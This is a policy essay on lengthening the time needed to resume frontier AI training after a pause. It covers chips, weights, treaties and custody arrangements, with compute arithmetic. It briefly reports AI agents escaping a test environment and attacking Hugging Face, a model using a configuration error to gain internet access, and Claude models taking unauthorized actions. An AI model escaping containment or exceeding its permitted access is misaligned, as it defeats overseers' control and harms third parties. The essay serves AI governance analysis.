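# Mechanisms for making AI restraint harder to reverse

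## Why AI pauses are easy to end, and how resumption time is measured

AI restraint is a decision by a company or a state to stop building more capable AI, or to build it more slowly. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A company trains a frontier model by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips adjust the model's weights, the vast set of numbers that make it up, until it does well at its training task. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and continues with later stages such as reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. A developer can stop at any stage and can usually start again within weeks, because it still has its chips, weights, staff and legal freedom to continue.

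Several proposals would deliberately lengthen that restart, for example by destroying chips, deleting weights or writing a prohibition into law. They can be compared by resumption time, which is the time from a decision to end restraint until the developer or state is back at the capability level it had, or would have had, at the frontier. In the second half of 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused parts of their own work. Those pauses give an idea of how short resumption time is when a developer gives up almost nothing.

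### The pauses of 2026

In mid-July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework labels Critical. OpenAI had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company gave no timetable for the Astra work it was holding back, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which said that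 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

During the slowdown, OpenAI kept using its data centres for smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed both RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI itself judged when it was ready to resume, after having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. Training restarted with internet access barred, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier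 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to the same report, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year and had not verified the company's fixes for them.

Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it kept to its safety guardrails. In the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic specified that it had suspended certain cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. UA.News' summary of the filing, *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a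 month*, gives no date for their resumption.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well it acts as people intend). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress fell short by January, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

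By early December 2026, OpenAI had restarted every large activity it had announced stopping, while Anthropic's next pretraining run was still on hold until January. It is less clear whether OpenAI has resumed its smaller experimental runs and whether Anthropic is using its riskier environments again.

Neither company meant to stop permanently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. He still considers six weeks a large concession, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

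*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, questions how much the concession is worth. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is done. It still gives the concession some weight because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk weakens the objection about dates but not the one about who ends the pause, which also applies to OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also told investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company that decides when a pause ends therefore also stands to lose money while it lasts.

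### What a developer needs in order to resume

To train at the frontier again, a developer needs five things: chips, weights, code and methods, people, and permission together with money.

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do the arithmetic of training in parallel. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During a pause these machines stay in place and can serve customers or run smaller jobs, and moving them back to a large run is mostly a matter of scheduling. A developer without chips needs much more time, since it must order them, house them and find the electricity to run them.

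Weights are computer files, and whoever holds them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights of its best model during a pause can resume at the capability level where it stopped, and only has to make up the progress it missed. The weights also help it build the next model, since reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and researchers use existing models to write code and run experiments. Weights are also easy to copy. A thief who obtained Anthropic's weights would skip the most expensive part of the work, which helps explain why the company wants better security before it trains a stronger model. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

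Code and methods consist of training software, recipes for preparing data, and the results of experiments on what works. They determine algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a given capability takes. A company could delete its own files but not the papers that it and others have published.

Some of the method is never written down. Experienced engineers can tell a harmless irregularity in a training run from one that will ruin it, and a team that has worked together knows how to divide the job. This tacit knowledge resides in people. As part of its delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to safety projects, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). However, they still work at Anthropic, and management can move them back.

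Permission means that nobody with authority over the developer forbids the run, whether a regulator, a court, a contract partner or the developer's own board. Money belongs with permission because investors and lenders also decide whether a run goes ahead. In the 2026 pauses, the companies' own managements withdrew permission and could give it back. Lack of money was hardly the obstacle, since Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would put part of the permission outside the company's control.

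Of these five inputs, the pauses of 2026 withdrew permission for certain runs and left nearly everything else in place. Ending them required a decision and any security work the companies had set as a condition.

### Irreversibility and breakout time in nuclear policy

Arms controllers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, when the principle of irreversibility emerged in negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Since 2000 it has been part of disarmament discussions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), alongside transparency and verifiability. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, start from the common view that complete irreversibility is technically impossible, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons. A government with time,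 resources and a willingness to endure the backlash could always rebuild its programme.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from the London verification centre VERTIC, drew the consequence for the definition. They set aside the dictionary sense, in which an act either can or cannot be undone, and treated irreversibility as a scale of the cost and difficulty of reversal. Steps that a state can readily undo lie at the low end. Towards the high end is a state that has:

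- destroyed the fissile parts of its warheads and disposed of all other weapons-usable material;
- eliminated, disabled or converted the plants that produce such material and the plants that assemble warheads;
- placed all its fissile material under international safeguards, and given up or converted its delivery vehicles.

Even this state could rearm, but it would need a great deal of time and money, and other governments would probably notice. For that reason the three suggest that "unarmed" may be a better word than "disarmed". Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and depends on how much time, money and visible effort rearming would take. For AI, resumption time measures the first of these.

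Cliff and colleagues also separate irreversibility from verification, which people often treat as inseparable. Inspectors can deter a reversal by making discovery likely, but inspection alone cannot prevent one. Mayhew and colleagues estimate separately how hard each step toward disarmament would be to reverse and how hard it would be to verify. If outside auditors had certified every day of Anthropic's delay, that would have resolved the newsletter's complaint about dates, but the company could still have ended the delay whenever it liked.

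Breakout time puts a number on the danger that irreversibility is supposed to reduce. In its original use it is the time that a state, once it starts in earnest, needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at one year or more, by means of physical limits that have since come undone. The figure makes sense only in relation to what other governments must do in the interval. They have to detect the violation, agree on what it means and act. A breakout time is long enough when

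breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

and a year leaves room for inspectors, intelligence services and diplomats to do their part.

For AI, breakout time is how long a party needs to reach a capability that an agreement prohibits, once it starts in earnest. Resumption time is how long a developer needs to return to the frontier. If the prohibited level is above the old frontier, breakout takes longer than resumption, because the party must first return to the frontier and then go beyond it. But if the agreement sets the limit below the old frontier, so that the best earlier models are also prohibited, breakout can be shorter.

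### How the terms came into AI policy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how long an actor would take, from different starting points, to produce AI chips domestically, build an AI data centre or reach a particular capability level. MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The question is one of about 400 that the agenda lists for others to research. Barnett and Scher pose it for a scenario in which states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, and each state needs to know how much warning it would get. It is just as relevant to the outcome they prefer, a worldwide halt on frontier development that might have to last for decades.

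A proposal from September 2026, written in haste to appear before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, uses the Iran nuclear agreement as a model and recommends an AI breakout time of at least two to three years. This is the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted capability level to either fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without people, or the ability to carry out biological attacks on humans. Most plans for a pause start by naming a dangerous capability or a limit on computing, and forbid whatever lies beyond it. This proposal sets the breakout time first, then permits the highest capability level that still leaves that much time.

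The author gives two reasons for that length. Slow institutions need about a year to react, and many of them hold their top-level meetings only once a year, though the author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The rest is a margin for error, because the author considers AI breakout much harder to forecast than nuclear breakout. Each additional pound of enriched uranium takes about as much work as the last, while each better AI model speeds up the making of the next. If the true time is a third of the estimate, governments can still respond when the estimate was three years, but probably not when it was one year, since they would have only four months.

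No measurement supports the factor of three, which could as easily be two or ten. Meeting the target would also take more than a freeze. The author believes that full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so an agreement that left today's models and chips in place would miss the target from the start. The agreement would have to permit fewer chips or weaker models, so the proposal includes deleting some of the strongest models. The two limits can substitute for each other. For example, the author supposes that a pause allowing GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing only the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

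### The formula and a baseline developer

The five inputs combine into a rough estimate:

**Resumption time = max(wait for chips, wait for people, wait for permission) + F / (N × p × u)**

F is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train the model. N is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and u is the share of time the chips do useful work. Money counts as part of permission.

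The formula takes the maximum of the three waits because they can overlap. A developer can recruit while its chips are on order, and training begins when the last missing input arrives. If chips take twelve months, a new team six and a licence two, training starts after twelve months. It would still start after twelve if recruiting the team took eleven. A mechanism that lengthens one of the shorter waits therefore adds no delay by itself, though it would matter if the longest wait proved shorter than expected. Sometimes one wait cannot start until another ends, as when no lender will finance chips until the licence exists. The two waits then add up, and the formula's result is too low.

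F, the training compute needed, depends on a developer's weights and methods. A developer that kept its old weights needs no training to regain its earlier level of capability, so F covers only the progress it missed. If it deleted them, F covers a whole new training run. Better methods reduce F for the same capability, and others keep improving those methods while a developer is paused.

The baseline case is a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a stock of chips counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents if it has the computing speed of that many H100s. Let F be 5×10^26 operations, and let the chips do useful work half of the time, with the rest lost to moving data between chips, faults and restarts. Then:

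N × p × u = 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5×10^19 operations per second

F / (N × p × u) = 5×10^26 / 5×10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

If this developer had deleted its models and kept its chips, code, staff and permission, it would be back after slightly less than four months. The result moves in proportion to each quantity:

| Change from the baseline | Training time |
|---|---|
| None | 116 days |
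| Chips in useful work 30% of the time | 193 days |
| Half the chips (50,000) | 231 days |
| A tenth of the chips (10,000) | 3.2 years |
| Ten times the training compute (5×10^27) | 3.2 years |
| Ten times the training compute and ten times the chips | 116 days |

This training run would take at least two years if the developer had no more than about 16,000 H100-equivalents, and at least three years if it had no more than about 10,600.

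Breakout time can be calculated the same way, except that a party violating an agreement does not wait for permission, so only a lack of chips or people can delay its start. A law could therefore add years to the resumption time of a developer that obeys it without lengthening the breakout time of one that trains in secret, unless the law also takes away physical resources or makes detection likely.

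The baseline uses round numbers. Its F is a 2025 estimate, and there appears to be no public estimate for the closed models of 2026. Astra offers a partial check on N, since "more than 100,000" GPUs is the same order of magnitude as the baseline. If those GPUs were faster than the H100, the number of H100-equivalents was higher still. OpenAI also described the run as its largest ever, so its F may well exceed 5×10^26. A higher N shortens the time and a higher F lengthens it, as the last row of the table shows, so 116 days could remain a fair guess for a developer whose computing capacity has grown in step with its models.

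The formula also assumes that training is a single run that works the first time. In practice, developers abandon some runs, repeat others and use a lot of computing on experiments before a large run. They also have to collect and clean data, and a company that had deleted its files would have to do this again. Pretraining is followed by later stages, with tests in between, and most of what OpenAI stopped in August and September was in those later stages. Each of these omissions makes the real time longer than the formula's estimate, so with methods held constant, 116 days is closer to a minimum than an average for a developer that has to repeat the baseline run from scratch.

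## The case for destroying, retiring or selling the chips

Chips enter the formula twice. A developer that has none must wait for them, and the number it has, N, determines how long the training run takes. They are also the only one of the five inputs that nobody can copy, publish or carry in their head. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, count it and keep people from using it, and because very few companies produce it.

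### The argument for removing the hardware

An essay from April 2026 takes this furthest. It attributes most AI progress to enormous spending on hardware, and concludes that governments could stop it by getting rid of the AI chips already in data centres and the factories that make new ones. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in stray chips, perhaps well above the market price. The United States and China would need to agree first, and each would need a way to check on the other. The author also expects some surveillance of former chip engineers, to make sure they do not start again in secret.

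The essay defends this plan mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Most other ways of restraining AI leave the chips in place and monitor how people use them. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, that monitoring has to extend to smaller and smaller computers, until governments are watching nearly everyone. If a disaster comes suddenly instead, governments may resort to bombing data centres. The author thinks that removing the hardware early would avoid both outcomes, and that consumers would lose little, because phones and laptops have improved much less than AI hardware over the past decade. The plan becomes weaker with delay, because more chips end up in more places and the models that anyone can download keep improving.

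The plan relies on AI chips being made by only a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of modern ones, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, using optics from the German company Zeiss. Closing ASML and Zeiss would cut off the supply of new EUV machines, but installed machines would keep working, so governments would also have to close the chipmakers that own them, including Samsung, which can also make modern AI chips, and Intel.

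In the MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that leaves existing chips running under inspection. They considered the objection that a country that broke the treaty could move too fast for others to stop it. If governments decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, they wrote, a country might need "a decade or more" to assemble the hardware for such an attempt. That is several times the two to three years of breakout time that the September 2026 proposal asks for. They still let the chips exist, mainly to keep today's AI services available.

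### Four acts and what undoes each

"Getting rid of the chips" can mean four different acts, and the time needed to undo them ranges from days to a decade.

| Act | What undoes it | Wait before training can start |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off or storing them | Powering them up again | Days to weeks |
| Selling them | Buying or renting others | About a month if someone has spare capacity, a year or more if not |
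| Scrapping them while factories stay open | Ordering new ones | About 3 to 11 months, going by the waits of 2023 and 2024 |
| Closing the factories and their suppliers | Rebuilding an industry | At least four years for a factory, perhaps a decade or more if the suppliers are gone too |

Switching chips off barely differs from an ordinary pause, because the owner keeps the machines, the building and the power connection. The same is true of switching off a chip factory. PauseAI reports that ASML's chipmaking machines can be shut down remotely, mostly as a precaution against an invasion of Taiwan, but whoever shuts them down can presumably turn them on again.

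A developer that scraps its chips has to wait for new ones. In early 2024, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months, from eight to eleven months at the height of the shortage in 2023. Adding the baseline's 116 days of training gives a resumption time of roughly seven to fifteen months. The UBS estimates are a few years old, but demand in 2026 again far exceeded supply, so the upper end may be the better estimate.

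That estimate assumes that the developer kept its data centre. If it demolished the building too, it could build another while the chips were on order, so the delay would be the longer of the two waits. The fastest large data centre build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI completed in 122 days, according to The Tech Capital (2026). Critics allege that xAI ran the site's gas turbines without the necessary permits, so a developer that waits for permits and a grid connection should expect to take longer.

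The deals that Anthropic listed in May 2026 suggest how long a well-funded customer normally waits for computing capacity. Anthropic expected an existing data centre to be available within the month, close to a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of the year, and a larger supply from Google and Broadcom starting only in 2027.

Building a chip factory takes several years even when everything else is in place. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with its own engineers, its existing suppliers and American subsidies. Buyers of EUV machines usually wait a year or more for delivery. Money is a smaller obstacle than time. PauseAI puts the cost of a modern factory at $10 billion to $20 billion and a lithography machine at $200 million, while Anthropic alone has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity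 from a single supplier.

### How solid the decade is

The longest delay in the table rests on thin evidence. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, also estimates that copying the chip supply chain would take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. But it drew on the same MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty, so the two estimates are not independent, and neither source shows how it reached the figure.

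The history of EUV lithography makes it plausible that rebuilding chip production would take many years. ASML delivered its first prototype machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers only began using the technology in volume in 2019. A country starting over would know that the method works and could read the published research, which should save years. But it would lack the engineers who know how to make the machines reliable, unless it could hire them. It would also have to do much of the work in sequence, because a factory cannot begin production without lithography machines and nobody can fill a data centre before the factory delivers chips.

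If governments closed only the factories with EUV machines, a state that kept its older factories could make useful AI chips from the first day. PauseAI reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has a working 7-nanometre process although export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. A lower number of nanometres denotes a newer process with smaller, more efficient circuits. SMIC's process produces many defective chips, but 7-nanometre chips are good enough for a great deal of AI. TSMC used a process of that class for the Nvidia A100, and PauseAI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 A100s. The wait for such chips would be a decade only if the older factories also closed, or if inspectors made sure that they produced nothing suitable for AI.

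If Anyone Builds It proposes the second option, in which factories would keep making chips for phones and other products while monitors checked that none were specialised for AI. This is cheaper than closing every factory, but it requires some of the monitoring that the April essay's proposal was meant to avoid. Still, monitoring a few dozen factories would be much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer.

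Closing factories does nothing about chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. By the earlier calculation, a party with 16,000 hidden H100-equivalents could repeat the baseline run in about two years. In June 2026, the computing capacity Anthropic rented from a single supplier included about 325,000 Nvidia chips, some twenty times as many. A buyback would therefore have to recover nearly every large stock of chips in the world for the decade to matter.

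Hiding a stock that size is hard, which supports the case for removal. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a bunker running 10,000 of the most advanced chips on diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day. The baseline run takes 1,157 days on 10,000 H100s, so the operators would have to conceal or explain more than a thousand deliveries. This calculation assumes that training will keep requiring as much computation as it does now, but better methods reduce the requirement every year.

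### Selling 90 percent of the cluster

Suppose that the baseline developer sells 90,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it trains only on the remaining chips, the baseline run takes about 1,157 days instead of 116, a delay of almost three years. But the developer still has its methods, staff and money, and it can rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and charges customers to use them. In the table's scenario, the developer can rent suitable capacity after 30 days and starts training then.

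| After the sale, the developer | Wait | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| rents nothing | 0 days | 1,157 days | 1,157 days |
| rents 20,000 H100-equivalents | 30 days | 386 days | 416 days |
| rents 40,000 | 30 days | 231 days | 261 days |
| rents 90,000 | 30 days | 116 days | 146 days |
| rents 90,000 after a year's wait | 365 days | 116 days | 481 days |

A developer that rents back all the chips it sold ends up 30 days behind where it would have been without the sale. Even a year's wait for rented chips cuts the total by more than half.

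Thirty days is optimistic, but it has a precedent. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. It expected to be using more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, over twice the baseline cluster, within the month. SpaceX's share prospectus gave a slightly slower schedule, with capacity increasing through May and June at a reduced fee. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the two companies' filings, shows that the deal had by then grown to about 325,000 chips across two sites, at $1.25 billion a month. By October the companies had enlarged it again. The fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

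Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, which left it severely short of computing capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It found so many chips within weeks, without a long-standing reservation, which suggests that a rich developer ending its restraint could do the same. However, the deal depended on SpaceX having a large site that it did not much want to use, so another developer might not find chips as quickly.

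SpaceX's reasons for giving up Colossus 1 matter for the estimate because a developer renting in a hurry may get similar chips. The site contains several generations of chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the mixture made it unsuitable for training Grok, xAI's own model, so Anthropic was using it to run existing models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If such chips did useful work only 30 percent of the time, a run on 100,000 of them would take 193 days, or 223 days including the wait. That is well above 146 days but still less than a fifth of 1,157 days.

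A second contract suggests that customers wait a few months for capacity that is not yet running. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX. It pays a reduced fee until the delivery deadline of 30 September and $920 million a month after that. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, infer from the discount that SpaceX still had to install the chips when it made the deal.

The cost of renting would hardly deter a large developer. SpaceX's June price works out at about $3,850 per chip per month, so 90,000 chips would cost about $350 million a month. Either party could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the shortest commitment would be six months, at a cost of about $2.1 billion. At the price Scher and colleagues give for new chips, the developer would have received about $2.8 billion for the 90,000 it sold. Used chips sell for less, but the sale could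 still cover most or all of that rent.

A sale would therefore substantially lengthen resumption time only if chips were so scarce that nobody had any to rent, or if the developer had also bound itself not to rent. The second condition depends on contracts and law rather than on the hardware.

### Where the sold chips go

Selling chips does not reduce the number in the world. In a shortage they go to whoever can pay most, probably another AI company. For example, SpaceX made a deal to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* recounts that Musk had publicly called Anthropic "evil" a few months before the deal. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

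Suppose the buyer of the 90,000 chips is a rival with a cluster of the baseline size. The rival would then have 190,000 chips and could finish the baseline run in 61 days instead of 116, while the seller would be slower than before. If the rival is less careful than the seller, the sale has probably made matters worse. A sale also distorts resumption time as a measure. The frontier moves faster when a rival has the chips, so part of the added time would come from the rival's progress, which does not improve safety.

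Scrapping avoids this. Each chip destroyed reduces the world's computing power, at least until factories replace it. Replacement may be quick, but factories run near capacity in a shortage, so every chip the developer reorders is one that another buyer does not get. A single developer that scraps its chips therefore sets itself back by months and reduces the world's total slightly. To reduce the total for years, governments would have to close the factories too.

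### The uranium purchase

The nearest precedent in weapons dismantlement is the United States' purchase of Russian weapons uranium. The two governments agreed in February 1993 that Russia would remove 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, from its weapons programme over twenty years. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. Over those two decades, fuel made from the uranium supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity.

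The sale to a former enemy was safe because Russia diluted the uranium before shipping it. Bombs use uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235, while most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent. Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with a much larger amount of slightly enriched uranium until it was suitable only for reactors, and American monitors had access to the process. A country with enrichment plants could turn the fuel back into weapons material with about a quarter of the work needed to start from natural uranium. But once the fuel was in American reactors, Russia could not get it back, and the reactors consumed it.

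The purchase made one part of Russia's arsenal very hard to recover, though Russia kept its enrichment plants and a large stock of other weapons uranium. Both sides gained something, because Russia needed money in the 1990s and American power companies needed fuel.

Chips have no equivalent of diluting uranium to 5 percent enrichment, because training a model and running one use the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips. No setting makes a chip useless for training while still letting it serve customers well, though several measures come close.

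**Licensing.** Chips could carry firmware, the software built into a device, that stops them after a certain amount of work unless the user obtains a licence. PauseAI thinks this could be ready within a year. It is more like a lock than dilution, since whoever holds the keys can restore full capacity in moments. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to update their firmware, so they may also be able to avoid the lock. How long a lock holds depends on who has the keys and the chips.

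Researchers are working on chips that destroy themselves when someone breaks set conditions. Destroying a chip this way would be as hard to undo as scrapping it. PauseAI says the work is at an early stage and may be slow. It would not help with chips already in use.

Slowing the connections between chips would hinder large training runs more than serving customers, because training depends more on chips exchanging data quickly. The closest thing to diluted chips that anyone has sold is the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China after the American export rules of 2022. As with dilution, the owner could not undo the limit without buying different chips. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, then among the best open-weight models, on about 2,000 H800s, using methods its engineers had adapted to the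 slow links. A much stricter limit might have stopped DeepSeek, but it would also have made the chips worse at running large models, which are spread over several chips.

**Dispersal.** Owners could sell the chips in small lots. The MIRI draft treaty would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Selling the baseline cluster in lots of 16 would create 6,250 owners. Anyone who wanted a training cluster would have to buy from thousands of them, which would be slow and conspicuous. Of the four measures, dispersal is the most like mixing weapons uranium into a larger volume of harmless material. Without a ban on concentration, though, a broker could gather the chips again.

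None of these measures would let a developer sell chips to a rival as safely as Russia sold its uranium. Combining some of them, such as slow links and dispersal, might provide part of that safety, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### What it costs and who pays

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, which makes the baseline cluster worth about $3.1 billion. *If Anyone Builds It* gives $30,000 per chip, or $3 billion for the cluster. Both figures leave out the building, the network and the power supply. The developer's shareholders and lenders lose the whole amount if it scraps the chips, but only the difference between the purchase price and the resale price if it sells them.

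At SpaceX's June price, renting out 100,000 chips would bring in about $385 million a month, so the lost rent would exceed the value of the chips after about eight months. Some of that rent pays for electricity and staff, which a closed data centre does not need. A developer that sells its own AI services could lose more. The Decoder put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $30 billion in the spring of 2026, when a lack of chips was forcing the company to limit how much customers could use.

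Those customers are also worse off, because a developer without chips cannot run its existing models, including ones that nobody considers dangerous. Some AI chips also run weather and physics simulations, though *If Anyone Builds It* infers from Nvidia's sales that AI accounts for the vast majority of their use. A reader commenting on the newsletter therealartificialintelligence compared the plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water, because medicine, finance and science all rely on computing. The comparison is fair if governments close factories that also make ordinary chips, but much weaker if they remove only AI chips, which hospitals and banks mostly managed without ten years ago.

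Closing the factories would spread the losses to TSMC, ASML and their employees and suppliers, and to Taiwan, whose economy depends heavily on chipmaking. The April essay proposes compensation, which would move the cost from owners to taxpayers. At twice the price of a new H100, a government would pay about $6 billion for the baseline cluster and about $20 billion for as many chips as SpaceX was renting to Anthropic in June. These sums cover only the hardware, and owners would also want payment for the business they were giving up. They would have more bargaining power than Russia had in 1993 because they are not short of money.

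If governments planned to pay well above the market price, chip factories would have to close first, because companies could otherwise profit by making more chips to hand in, which would raise the total cost. The United States also got fuel for its money, whereas a government that buys chips to destroy them gets nothing it can use or resell. It could recover part of the expense only by keeping the chips and running them for permitted work.

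## The case for putting the chips under a third party's control

A government that keeps chips running for permitted work can also use them to resume the work it has stopped. Several proposals try to solve this by giving an outsider some control over the chips. Inspectors can monitor what the chips do. A custodian can hold them, guarding the building and controlling its power supply. Or the owner can keep the chips, but they stop working unless a key-holder keeps authorising them. Only the last two are third-party custody, meaning that someone other than the owner physically holds the chips or holds the keys they need to run.

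### How an owner takes control back

How quickly the owner could resume depends heavily on whether it is a company or a state. A company cannot expel inspectors sent by its own government, so it can resume only once that government relents, whereas a state can expel inspectors within hours. The table covers this harder case, in which a state has the baseline cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and wants to repeat the baseline run.

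| Arrangement | What the state does | When others know | Resumption time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors watch | Sends them home | Within hours | About 116 days |
| A custodian holds the chips on the state's own soil | Seizes the building | Within hours | About 4 to 5 months |
| A custodian holds the chips abroad | Orders new chips | When the orders come to light | About 7 to 15 months |
| A key-holder controls a lock in firmware | Rewrites the firmware | Within days, when licence requests stop | Unmeasured, perhaps little more than 116 days |
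| A key-holder controls a lock in the circuits | Breaks the lock or replaces the chips | Within days, when licence requests stop | Unmeasured, at most 7 to 15 months |

The second row allows up to a month for reconnecting a building whose custodian has cut the power or the cables. The estimate of 7 to 15 months is for a state that can buy new chips and waits as long for them as buyers did in 2023 and 2024. If suppliers refused to sell to it, a state without its own chip factories would need at least four years to build one. A state that had kept its old model weights would need less time in every case.

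Locks and inspectors also make up for each other's weaknesses. Expelling the inspectors does not unlock the chips, because the authorisation comes from outside. But without inspectors, the key-holder could miss a gradual theft, in which the owner reports a few thousand chips as broken, opens them in a laboratory and keeps requesting licences for the rest.

Detection is quick in most of these cases, so other governments have nearly all of the resumption time to respond. Four months is still far short of the September 2026 proposal's target of two to three years of breakout time. Only the arrangements that leave the state without usable chips come close to that target, and only if nobody sells the state new ones.

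### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest worked design is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It relies mainly on inspectors. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and both would sit on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

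- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand in its code, give supervised access to its data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
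- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 operations, and the baseline run is 500 times over the ban. The baseline cluster performs 5×10^19 useful operations a second, so it would reach 10^22 in a little over three minutes and 10^24 in about five and a half hours. Monthly inspections would catch a violation far too late, which is why the draft requires approval beforehand and continuous monitoring afterwards.

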